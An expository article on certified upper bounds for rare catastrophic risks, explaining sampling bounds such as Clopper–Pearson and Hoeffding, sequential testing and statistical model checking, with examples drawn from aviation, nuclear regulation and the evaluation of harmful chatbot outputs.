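# Can Approximate Probabilistic Inference Give Sound Upper Bounds on Catastrophic Risk?

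## What a certified upper bound on risk is

Probabilistic inference is the calculation of how likely different outcomes are, given a mathematical model and relevant data. Exact calculation usually requires adding up more possibilities than any computer can process, so people approximate by drawing random samples, simplifying the model, or stopping a long calculation early. An answer close to the truth is good enough for a weather forecast. A regulator deciding whether an aircraft may carry passengers needs more, because an estimate that is too low could lead to the approval of an unsafe aircraft. The regulator would like a certified upper bound, which is a number that cannot be lower than the true probability of a stated harm as long as a stated list of assumptions holds. It is unclear whether a limited amount of computation can produce such a bound for a catastrophe, and whether the bound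 would be small enough to be useful.

### Events, estimates and bounds

An event is a set of outcomes, such as "the flight ends in the loss of the aircraft" or "the chatbot's reply contains working instructions for a bomb". An event has a probability only under a distribution, which specifies how often each input and each set of conditions occurs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a request to a language model, the program behind a chatbot, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even with no attempt to trick the model. "The probability that this model does harm" is therefore undefined until someone specifies who is using the model and what they are asking.

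An estimate of an event's probability p is a number meant to be close to p, and it may fall on either side. Suppose a fault strikes one run in a million, and an engineer estimates its probability by watching 1,000 runs and dividing the number of faults by the number of runs. About 999 times in 1,000, she will see no fault and her estimate will be zero. The remaining time, it will be about a thousand times too high. A fault like this is called a rare event because its probability is too small for it to show up in a practical number of random trials. The engineer's estimate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals p. Angell and colleagues use a more sophisticated sampling scheme whose estimates are also unbiased and can also fall below p.

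An upper bound is a number that is at least p, either always or with a stated confidence. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, each of which fails on a given day with probability at most 0.001. The probability that both fail on the same day is also at most 0.001, however the pumps affect each other, because both failing requires the first to fail. If the pumps fail independently, the two probabilities multiply and the bound drops to one in a million. This thousandfold improvement depends entirely on independence, which would not hold if one power cable fed both pumps. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe enough, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), calls for separate studies of independence.

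A certificate is an upper bound together with its assumptions and the computation or proof that supports it. A bound of one in a million that relies on independence is not a certificate unless it states that assumption.

A method is sound if its stated guarantee holds in every case its assumptions allow. One counterexample makes it unsound, however well it does on typical problems. Soundness alone is easy to get, because a method that always returns 1 as its upper bound on a probability is sound. That bound is vacuous, meaning that it is valid but too large to inform any decision. The difficulty is in finding a sound method that gives small bounds.

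### Four strengths of guarantee

The first pump bound is the strongest sort of guarantee. Whenever the premises hold the conclusion holds, and luck plays no part.

A bound from random samples can't be that strong, because samples sometimes mislead. Suppose a device passes 20 independent trials without a failure. If its failure probability were above 0.14, it would pass all 20 less than 5% of the time, so the engineer reports "at most 0.14, with 95% confidence". The confidence level means that the procedure, repeated many times on any device, gives a correct bound in at least 95% of cases. It does not follow that this particular device's failure probability has a 95% chance of being under 0.14. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of a sound statistical method on this idea, requiring the share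 of correct results to reach the stated confidence for every possible value of the probability p.

Many common statistical formulas give a weaker guarantee. As Budde and colleagues point out, they reach the stated confidence only on average over all values of p, so they can be wrong too often at some values. Suppose an inspector has 100 machines, of which 95 fail once in a million runs and five fail once in ten. If the inspector certifies that every machine's failure probability is at most 0.01, 95% of the certificates are right, but all five dangerous machines are wrongly certified. Bayesian calculations also give an average guarantee, with the average taken over the analyst's prior beliefs.

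The weakest guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data or computing time. Value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the probability that a step-by-step process ever reaches a bad state, has this kind of guarantee. Suppose a machine at each step breaks with probability one in a million, retires safely with the same probability, and otherwise keeps running. By symmetry, it eventually breaks with probability one half. Value iteration starts from zero and computes the chance of a break within one step, then within two steps, and so on. Users commonly stop it when the answer changes by less than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.00001, it stops after the first step and gives an answer of one in a million. If it ran forever, it would converge to one half. Budde and colleagues recall that this stopping rule can give arbitrarily wrong results, and that researchers have since fixed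 the problem in many settings. It is often possible to prove that an approximation converges with more computation, but such a proof doesn't limit the error when the computation stops.

### Why safety needs a bound from above

Let t be the largest probability of some harm that society will tolerate. A system is "safe enough" if p, its probability of causing that harm, is at most t. An upper bound on p that is below t proves that the system is safe enough. A lower bound below t does not, since even a system that causes the harm every time satisfies "p is at least one in a million". If the lower bound exceeds t, it shows that the system is not safe enough. If t lies between the two bounds, the question is undecided, and the system may be safe enough even though the bounds are too loose to prove it.

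Much ordinary testing of AI systems searches for failures, so it gives lower bounds on risk. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the model's most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Each harmful answer proves that the model has a nonzero probability of answering that request harmfully. The low single-answer rates could easily have been mistaken for evidence of safety, but they set no useful upper bound on the share of requests that would get a harmful answer in 10,000 tries.

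### Additive and relative error

An approximation with additive error ε lies within ε of p, whatever p is. One with relative error δ lies within δp of p, so the permitted gap shrinks as p does. *Querying Incomplete Numerical Data* (2022), a paper on databases with missing values, uses a typical additive guarantee, which requires the algorithm's output to be within ε of the true value with probability at least 0.75.

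Now let p be one in a million and the additive error 0.001. The method may return zero and stay within its guarantee, but it could also do so for an event nine hundred times as likely. The only upper bound that follows from its output is the output plus 0.001. Leaving aside negative outputs, the smallest upper bound a user can get is therefore 0.001, which is valid but a thousand times the true probability.

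A guarantee on relative error is more useful. If an estimate is within a fraction δ of p, and δ is less than 1, then p is at most the estimate divided by 1 − δ. For example, an estimate of 1.2 in a million with a relative error of one half gives an upper bound of 2.4 in a million. At δ = 1 the guarantee gives no upper bound, because an estimate of zero satisfies it for any p.

For this reason, researchers who simulate rare events measure relative error. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) treats an output of zero as a substantial error, although its additive error is tiny. For plain random sampling, the standard deviation of a single trial divided by p is √((1 − p)/p). This ratio is about 1,000 when p is one in a million and grows without limit as p shrinks, which is why estimating rare events this way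 takes large samples.

The user can't always choose the kind of error. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) analyzes a dataset of algorithms and reports that, of the problems with approximation algorithms, roughly 32% allow only additive error and roughly 40% allow only relative error. Numerical problems usually fall in the additive group.

### Repeated use

A deployed system carries a risk of harm each time it is used. If each use causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, then all n uses are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one causes harm with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully. On average, it gives one harmful answer a day. Their footnote also gives the formula's value as about 1, but the chance of at least one harmful answer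 on a given day is about 0.63, because some days have two or three and others have none. Over a week, the chance rises to 0.999.

The same calculation can also find how small p must be to meet a given target. To keep the chance of even one harmful answer in a year below 1% at a million queries a day, p must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 36 billion. Angell and colleagues note that people send language models billions of queries a day. At a billion a day, p must be a thousand times smaller. A single harmful answer is far less serious than a catastrophe, and for most kinds of harm nobody would require p to be this low.

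The formula requires the uses to be independent. Even if they are not, the chance of at least one harm is at most n × p. In the example n × p equals 1, so without further assumptions, a per-query bound of one in a million gives only a vacuous bound for a single day's traffic.

### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

Nuclear power and aviation have worked with explicit numbers for risk for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) is a history of the commission's safety goals for reactors. The table lists its main figures beside those for aircraft.

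| Source | Event | Target |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | One catastrophic failure condition (multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft) | about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less |
| FAA | One hazardous failure condition (for example, serious or fatal injuries to a few people) | about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour or less |
| NRC | Damage to the reactor core | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year |
| NRC | Large release of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate | 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year |
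| NRC | Large release of radioactivity at any time | 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year |

A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years, so no test programme could measure such a rate directly. According to the FAA, the figure comes from a rather rough calculation made in the 1960s by the British authorities certifying Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which left 10⁻⁷. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. A calculated value up to three times the target can still count as "on the order of" it.

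The FAA requires more than a calculated probability that meets the 10⁻⁹ limit. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and the calculation is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

The underlying goals for reactors concern deaths. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk from all other accidents. A similar 0.1% rule covers cancer deaths within ten miles. Core damage and early release serve as simpler stand-ins. The Commission chose to compare its goals with mean estimates, so a reactor can meet them without a proven upper bound. In 1990 it judged the uncertainties still too large for the numerical objectives to serve as licensing requirements. Risk figures have since become more important in licensing. Under Part 53, the new US licensing route for reactors,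 applicants must show an appropriate level of safety based on comprehensive risk metrics, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

So neither industry relies on certified upper bounds in the strict sense. Both combine an estimate with design rules and engineering judgment, and aviation also has a long service record. A new kind of system has no such record, so any judgment that it is safe would have to depend more on the bound.

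### The chain from the world to the number

Suppose a company wants to state an upper bound on the probability that its chatbot helps someone build a bomb. That probability depends on the world, in this case on what users will type next year and what they will do with the answers. The company can't calculate with the world directly, so it builds a model of it, perhaps a collection of last month's queries. A more ambitious model is a world model, which describes mathematically how actions lead to outcomes. Any model leaves things out. The FAA, for example, does not consider it feasible to put numbers on flight-crew errors, so the calculation omits them.

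A certified bound also needs a definition of harm that a machine can apply. Angell and colleagues use a judge program that scores each answer between 0 and 1, and they count scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. If a harm detector like this misses half of the harmful answers, the true rate of harm is twice the rate measured in the samples.

The computation then derives a bound from the model and the definition. Either the mathematics or the software can contain errors. Budde and colleagues found that many existing tools use unsound statistics. The conference version of their paper has two reversed inequalities in the derivation of a bound, although the bound is correct.

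An upper bound stays valid despite an error at any of these links if the error can only raise the number. A model that exaggerates the danger may, however, make the bound vacuous. If an error can lower the number, the company has to bound that error and add the result to the total.

Decision-makers often receive the reported number without the confidence level, the distribution or the assumptions behind it. The number also seldom includes any allowance for the chance that the safety argument itself is mistaken.

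## Bounds from random samples

The most direct way to bound a failure probability is to run the system many times and count the failures. This doesn't require knowing how the system works, but every run must have the same probability p of failing, and no run can affect another.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Suppose k of n runs fail. For a system with failure probability p, the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is

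P(K ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. This chance falls as p rises, because a worse system is less likely to do so well. At one value of p it equals α, the error rate that the tester accepts, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. That value is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound.

The bound is sound for any true failure probability p. It rises with the number of failures, so it is below p only when the count is at most some number k*. Since the bound for k* failures is below p, a system with failure probability p produces k* or fewer failures with probability less than α. The bound is therefore too low with probability less than α. Budde and colleagues recommend it over the common textbook formulas, which lack this guarantee.

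When no run fails, the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives a bound of 1 − α^(1/n). For large n, the bound is close to ln(1/α)/n, or 3/n at 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to sets of prompts for testing chatbots. With no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, and with none to 2,100, it is 0.14%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies a two-sided interval to chatbot answers, dividing α between a lower and an upper limit. With no failures, its upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3.7/n. A tester who wants only an upper bound can assign all of α to it.

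Each failure raises the bound. At 95% confidence and large n, it is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control programs that learn by trial and error, lists how many runs it takes to certify a failure probability of at most 5% at 90% confidence: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. Planning for a few failures is often worth the extra runs. Certifying a failure probability of at most 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 runs with no failures, and a system with a true failure probability of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing them all without a failure.

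### Three inequalities for scored outcomes

Clopper–Pearson works only for yes-or-no outcomes, but other inequalities also cover scores from 0 to 1. Let p̂ be the average of n independent scores, and let p now be its expected value.

Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that p̂ falls short of p by ε or more at no more than exp(−2nε²). According to Budde and colleagues, Okamoto proved it for yes-or-no outcomes in 1959, and Hoeffding's version is more general. Setting the right-hand side equal to α gives the upper bound

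p ≤ p̂ + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

*An Abstract Monte-Carlo Method for the Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* uses the same one-sided form to limit the chance of underestimating how often a program fails. It adds a margin to the estimated failure rate. This margin doesn't depend on the data, and halving it takes four times as many runs.

The relative Chernoff inequality makes the same assumptions and controls the ratio of p̂ to p. For any δ between 0 and 1,

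P(p̂ ≤ (1 − δ)p) ≤ exp(−δ²np/2).

Because p appears in the exponent, the number of runs that guarantees a given relative error depends on the probability the tester wants to know. She can still solve for the values of p that her data do not rule out. After n clean runs, these are p ≤ 2 ln(1/α)/n.

Empirical Bernstein inequalities use the sample variance v, which measures how much the observed outcomes differ from one another. They usually assume that all the outcomes come from the same distribution. In the form that Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009, the bound at confidence 1 − α is

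p ≤ p̂ + √(2v ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

When nearly all outcomes are alike, v is tiny and the last term dominates. That term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than Hoeffding's margin.

The table gives the number of runs, all without failure, that each method requires at 95% confidence.

| Bound to certify | Clopper–Pearson | Relative Chernoff | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
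| 1 in 100 | 299 | 600 | 862 | 14,979 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,992 | 8,609 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 6.0 million | 8.6 million | 1.5 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 6.0 billion | 8.6 billion | 1.5 quintillion |

When no run fails, Hoeffding's inequality requires 500,000 times as many runs as Clopper–Pearson to bound the failure probability at one in a million with the same confidence. Its margin has to be wide enough for a system that fails half the time, where outcomes vary most, so it is much wider than necessary when failures are rare.

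### The 1/p limit

No analysis of the same outcomes can soundly certify a bound with fewer clean runs than the Clopper–Pearson column lists. Suppose a method certifies "at most t" whenever all n runs are clean. A system whose failure probability is just above t produces n clean runs with probability very close to (1 − t)ⁿ, and the method then certifies it wrongly. A sound method must keep this probability at or below α, so n must be at least ln(1/α)/(−ln(1 − t)). For small t and 95% confidence, this is about 3/t, the Clopper–Pearson number.

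Choosing each test based on the earlier ones doesn't help. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the expected number of clean results that covers such adaptive evaluators. For a task with a single step and a single attempt, the bound reduces to the formula above. A result in *Algorithms for Probabilistically-Constrained Models of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization with Black-Box Distributions* (2008) also has the 1/p form, with a smaller constant. A corollary is that no fixed number of samples can reliably distinguish a probability of zero from a positive one.

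This limit matters even for prompt sets of the size developers use. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of one in a thousand would still produce no harmful answers on 520 independent prompts 59% of the time. Certifying that the chance of any harmful answer in a whole year of use is below 1% takes far more data, about 300 years' worth of traffic with no harmful answers, however busy the chatbot is.

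A tester can avoid the limit by knowing more than the final outcomes. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with proof. If a proof shows that a program can't fail outside a set of inputs with total probability w, the tester only needs to sample from that set. If w is one in a thousand, certifying a failure probability of at most one in a billion takes about three million runs without a failure, instead of three billion.

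Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues divide a dangerous task into milestones and test an AI agent on each one from a prepared starting point. A result is clean if the agent fails to pass the milestone. Suppose the agent must pass four milestones in one unbroken run. By their formula, 24 clean results at each milestone, 96 in all, are enough to certify at 95% confidence that it completes the task with probability at most one in a million, because the four probabilities multiply.

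Repeated attempts weaken the bound, and they weaken it more if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Ten clean results at each of four milestones are enough to certify, at 97.5% confidence, that the completion probability is at most 1%. An analytic version of that certificate covers 169 attempts at individual milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

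The milestone method also assumes that the agent's chance of passing each milestone in real use, after any possible history, is no higher than its chance in the test. The tests don't check this. Suppose the agent passes every milestone if a hidden condition holds, which has probability r, and passes none otherwise. The probability of passing any one milestone is r, and the probability of passing two in a row is also r, but multiplying the two separate probabilities gives r².

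### The argument over life-critical software

Two papers from 1993 explained what the 1/p limit means for software on which lives depend. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with a single copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

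Butler and Finelli also examined a proposal to shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the recorded stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. They allow one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they run in service. If a system receives one input a month in service and a tester can run an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. This doesn't help with a flight-control computer, which already handles about ten inputs a second or more in service.

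Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion using a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without failure should assign probability t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without failure. The observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours before giving the software an even chance of running for another billion. Someone who can test for only a thousand hours can conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours only if they more or less believed it before testing.

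Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify such a strong belief. A good development method provides only limited support. If it has produced a sufficiently reliable product ten times out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of only 11/12 that the next product will be reliable enough. Formal proofs concern a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining these sources supports a stronger claim, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that the claim would still fall far short of the required levels.

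A long service record can supply the missing hours. A post on the System Safety mailing list, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, infers that critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 have demonstrated a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour over hundreds of millions of hours. That rate agrees with the 3/n rule, but regulators had to approve the aircraft before the computers had accumulated those hours.

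Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reaffirmed the argument. They accepted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then become whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also clarified that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for, because some readers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand.

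Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software seldom has the constant failure probability these bounds assume, because it carries information over from one run to the next and its surroundings change. If a program has a counter that overflows and causes a failure on run 65,536, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives a bound of about one in 22,000 after 65,535 clean runs, even though the next run is certain to fail. Defenders of the statistics reply that failures are effectively random because nobody knows when a fatal input will arrive. This justifies the formula only if testing samples inputs and internal states as they occur in real use, and a test that never reaches the overflow doesn't do that. If Daniels and Tudor are right about a given program, no amount of such testing yields a valid bound. They also note that a bound applies only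 to the version tested, so testers generally have to restart the count after an update.

Industry standards differ in the same way. An informative annex to IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, lists three billion failure-free hours as the history that supports the strictest failure rates at 95% confidence. The aviation software standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data, on the grounds that the available methods did not deserve confidence.

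### Dependent trials

The overflowing counter is an extreme case of trials that affect each other. In chatbot tests, dependence usually comes from similar prompts. Suppose a benchmark has 300 prompts, ten from each of 30 templates, and the model always treats the prompts from one template alike. If the model never fails, the result is equivalent to 30 independent trials without a failure. The bound is then 9.5%, whereas treating all 300 prompts as independent would give 1%.

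Kaur gives a standard correction for milder cases. If each group has m prompts and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, the correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of n. This is a rough guide based on variance, and Kaur warns against putting the reduced number into the Clopper–Pearson formula as if it were a real count. Modeling the dependence directly is safer.

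Even the unit of counting can be unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Treating each prompt as one trial gives a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and as Kaur points out, nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published figures. Similarly, an expert who sends a chatbot a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has run one trial rather than a hundred.

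Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate the lowest confidence in the software's reliability that is consistent with an assessor's limited prior beliefs when failures may come in clusters. Unless the assessor is confident enough at the start, a growing run of successes eventually lowers this worst-case confidence, because a system that fails rarely, but then many times in a row, would also produce a long run of successes. In some scenarios, a few failures leave the assessor more confident than none, since an isolated failure followed by a success is evidence against clustering.

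### Stopping when the result looks good

The run counts from *CORE-RL* hold if the tester chooses one in advance. Suppose she plans 45 runs, sees a failure, extends the test to 77, sees a second failure and extends it again to 105. Each calculation alone has a 10% error rate, but if the system's failure probability is just above 5%, her chance of wrongly certifying it is 14.5% with two opportunities and 17.6% with three. If she recomputes the bound after every run and keeps testing indefinitely, the bound is certain to fall below the true probability eventually. Budde and colleagues classify this "sequential Clopper–Pearson" procedure as unsound.

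A tester can stop at any time without losing the guarantee if she treats the runs as a series of bets. She starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis that p is at least 0.01. Before each run she stakes half her money on a clean result, at odds that are fair if p is exactly 0.01. A clean run multiplies her money by about 1.005, and a failure halves it. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so her expected wealth never exceeds one dollar. Her chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a plan to stop at 20 dollars would have an expected value above one dollar. If she reaches 20 dollars, she can reject the hypothesis and certify p below 0.01 with 95% confidence, however often she checked the results.

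Ville's inequality is the general form of this argument. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) states it as an upper bound of 1/c on the probability that such a process ever reaches c when the hypothesis is true. The tester's wealth is an example of an e-value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, also explains e-values as a bettor's winnings.

The tester needs 595 clean runs to reach 20 dollars, roughly double the usual 299, but she can continue after a failure. Each failure adds about 138 clean runs to the total. The ordinary zero-failure test is equivalent to staking everything on every run, the largest bet she can make. She then reaches 20 dollars after exactly 299 clean runs, but loses all her money at the first failure.

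She can bet against every possible value of p at once and keep the values her bets don't rule out. The result is a confidence sequence, which has one interval for each sample size. With the stated confidence, all the intervals contain p simultaneously. *CELEUS* (2026) builds one this way to evaluate language models on part of a test set. Its guarantee covers the model's average result over a fixed pool of test items, so a claim about future users would need a further argument.

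A cruder construction divides the error rate among the sample sizes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates explanations of how neural networks work inside, assigns 6α/(π²n²) to sample size n. These shares add up to α, so the chance that any of the bounds is wrong is at most α. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) divides its error rate in the same way, so a program can stop making queries once its bound is tight enough. For rare events, the choice of inequality affects the number of trials needed more than the freedom to stop at any time does. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses Hoeffding's inequality, which would need about 33 trillion trials without the event to show with 95% confidence that its probability is at most one in a million. Clopper–Pearson with the same division of α would need about 38 million.

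### Choosing among many certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that a public authority set an acceptable failure rate for an AI system and certify the system only if an upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than that. Suppose the limit is 1% and a developer submits 100 versions, all with failure rates slightly above the limit, and each is tested separately on 299 runs. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. The developer will then sell a version that passed, even though its failure rate is above the limit.

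The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of certificates. With 100 versions, each test uses α = 0.0005 and requires 757 clean runs. The chance that at least one certificate is wrong is then at most 100 × 0.0005, or 5%, even if the tests depend on each other. The number of runs per version grows slowly, reaching 1,673 for a million versions. The same division works when one calculation relies on several bounds. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents, computes upper limits on two quantities from the same log and gives each Clopper–Pearson limit half of the permitted error.

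For the correction to work, the count must include every certificate that the developer could have presented, including those for versions it tested and dropped. Trying several sets of prompts or harm detectors and reporting the most favourable result also raises the count. A regulator who sees only the successful certificate cannot know what number to divide by. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues attach a similar condition to their certificates. If an evaluator chooses the milestones, the number of tests or the passing rule after seeing results, the combined procedure needs its own error calculation.

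## Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking automatically runs simulations of a probabilistic model of a system, written as a program, and counts the failures. Testers can use it when running the real system thousands of times would be too slow or too dangerous, or when the system hasn't been built yet. The resulting bound applies to the model, which may not match the real system.

### From a model to a verdict

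Suppose that in the cooling system with two pumps, a working pump breaks with probability 0.001 on any day, engineers fix a broken one with probability 0.5, and the pumps behave independently. The model has three states: no pumps down, one down and both down. It is a Markov chain, meaning that tomorrow's probabilities depend only on today's state.

The tester also needs an exact statement of the harm, which can be written in temporal logic, a notation for claims about the order and timing of events. Its operators include "eventually", "until" and "within t steps". *Statistical Model Checking*, a page in the manual for the widely used model checker PRISM, uses a notation in which P=? [ F<=365 "both_down" ] stands for the probability that both pumps are down on the same day within a year.

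The tool then simulates one year at a time. Each run starts with both pumps working, and the tool uses random numbers to determine what happens each day. The run ends when both pumps are down or the year is over, and the tool records whether both pumps went down. After enough runs, it applies a statistical method to the count of these failures to reach a verdict. The tool only has to store the current state, and the runs are independent as long as the random number generator is good.

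### Estimating the probability

In *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2004), the tester chooses an additive error ε and an error rate δ. The tool makes 4 ln(2/δ)/ε² runs and returns the share that satisfy the property, which is within ε of the true probability with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper's experiments used ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which takes about 949,000 runs. PRISM offers the same method with a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality, which needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs, or about 119,000 for the same ε and δ.

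The required number of runs grows slowly as δ shrinks, because only the logarithm of δ enters the formula. The fixed margin is the larger problem. In the pump model, the true probability is about 0.0011, so an accurate estimate with a margin of 0.01 gives an upper bound of about 0.011, about ten times the true value. With a typical number of failures in the same 119,000 runs, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be about 0.0018, even at an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰.

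### Testing against a threshold

A regulator may only want to know whether the probability is below some limit. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) uses the sequential probability ratio test, published by Abraham Wald in 1945, which stops sampling as soon as the evidence is strong enough. No practical number of runs can distinguish a probability just below the limit from one just above it, so the tester picks two values, p₁ and a larger p₀. The gap between them is the indifference region, where either verdict is acceptable.

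After m runs with d failures, the tool computes

R = [p₁ᵈ (1 − p₁)ᵐ⁻ᵈ] / [p₀ᵈ (1 − p₀)ᵐ⁻ᵈ],

which measures how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀ does. It accepts the system if R ≥ (1 − β)/α, rejects it if R ≤ β/(1 − α), and otherwise simulates another run. Here α is the permitted chance of accepting a system with p ≥ p₀, and β is the permitted chance of rejecting one with p ≤ p₁. The 2002 paper prints the two stopping conditions the wrong way round.

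With p₀ = 0.01, p₁ = 0.005 and both error rates set to 0.05, the tool accepts the system at R = 19 and rejects it at R = 1/19. Each clean run multiplies R by about 1.005 and each failure halves it, just as they changed the wealth of the tester who staked half her money on every clean run. The tool accepts the system if the first 585 runs are all clean and rejects it if five of the first 108 fail. It would accept the pump model after about 690 runs on average. If the true failure probability were inside the indifference region, the test could take thousands of runs.

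Passing the test shows only that p is below p₀, the top of the indifference region. Younes and Simmons center the region on the limit, so a tester who wants to use the limit as an upper bound has to move the region down until p₀ equals the limit. They also mention that the stopping rule is slightly approximate. By Ville's inequality, if p is at least p₀, the chance that R ever reaches 19 is at most 1/19, or 5.3%, slightly more than the promised 5%. Waiting until R reaches 20 lowers this bound to 5%.

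Some properties contain a second probability, such as "the plant reaches a state from which it will probably overheat within an hour". To label a single run, the tool must do further statistical tests on the states along it, and the label may be wrong. Younes and Simmons therefore compute the lowest and highest values of R consistent with the labels' error rates. The tool stops only when even the less favorable value has crossed the limit, so it needs more runs.

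### Which tools are sound

Budde and colleagues examined the default methods of 11 tools. Their classification of intervals as sound or unsound builds on a survey in *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024). The unsound intervals include the textbook Wald interval and the Wilson, Agresti–Coull, arcsine and logit intervals. These all rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent outcomes approximately follows a bell curve. A continuity correction makes the Wilson interval nearly sound, but its coverage, the share of repetitions in which it contains the true value, can still fall slightly below the stated confidence level when that level is high and p is close to 0 or 1.

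The Chow–Robbins procedure recomputes the Wald interval after every run and stops once the interval is narrow enough. Its coverage approaches the stated confidence as the requested width shrinks to zero, but is not guaranteed at any particular width. The table gives each tool's default for probabilities.

| Tool | Given a number of runs | Given a precision |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Okamoto (sound) | not available |
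| COSMOS | Clopper–Pearson (sound) | Chow–Robbins (unsound) |
| FIG | Wilson (unsound) | sequential Student's t (unsound) |
| HYPEG | not available | sequential Student's t (unsound) |
| MODES, before the audit | Okamoto (sound) | Chen (no proof) |
| MultiVeStA | not available | Chow–Robbins (unsound) |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto (sound) | Okamoto (sound) |
| PRISM | Student's t (unsound) | sequential Student's t (unsound) |
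| SBIP | normal (unsound) | Okamoto (sound) |
| SMC Storm | not available | Chen (no proof) |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper–Pearson (sound) | sequential Clopper–Pearson (unsound) |

Of the ten tools that let users request a precision, only two handle the request soundly, and both use Okamoto's inequality. For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, Okamoto's inequality requires 18,445 runs, while the Clopper–Pearson method requires at most 9,701. Budde and colleagues, some of whom develop the tool MODES, have since made Clopper–Pearson its default.

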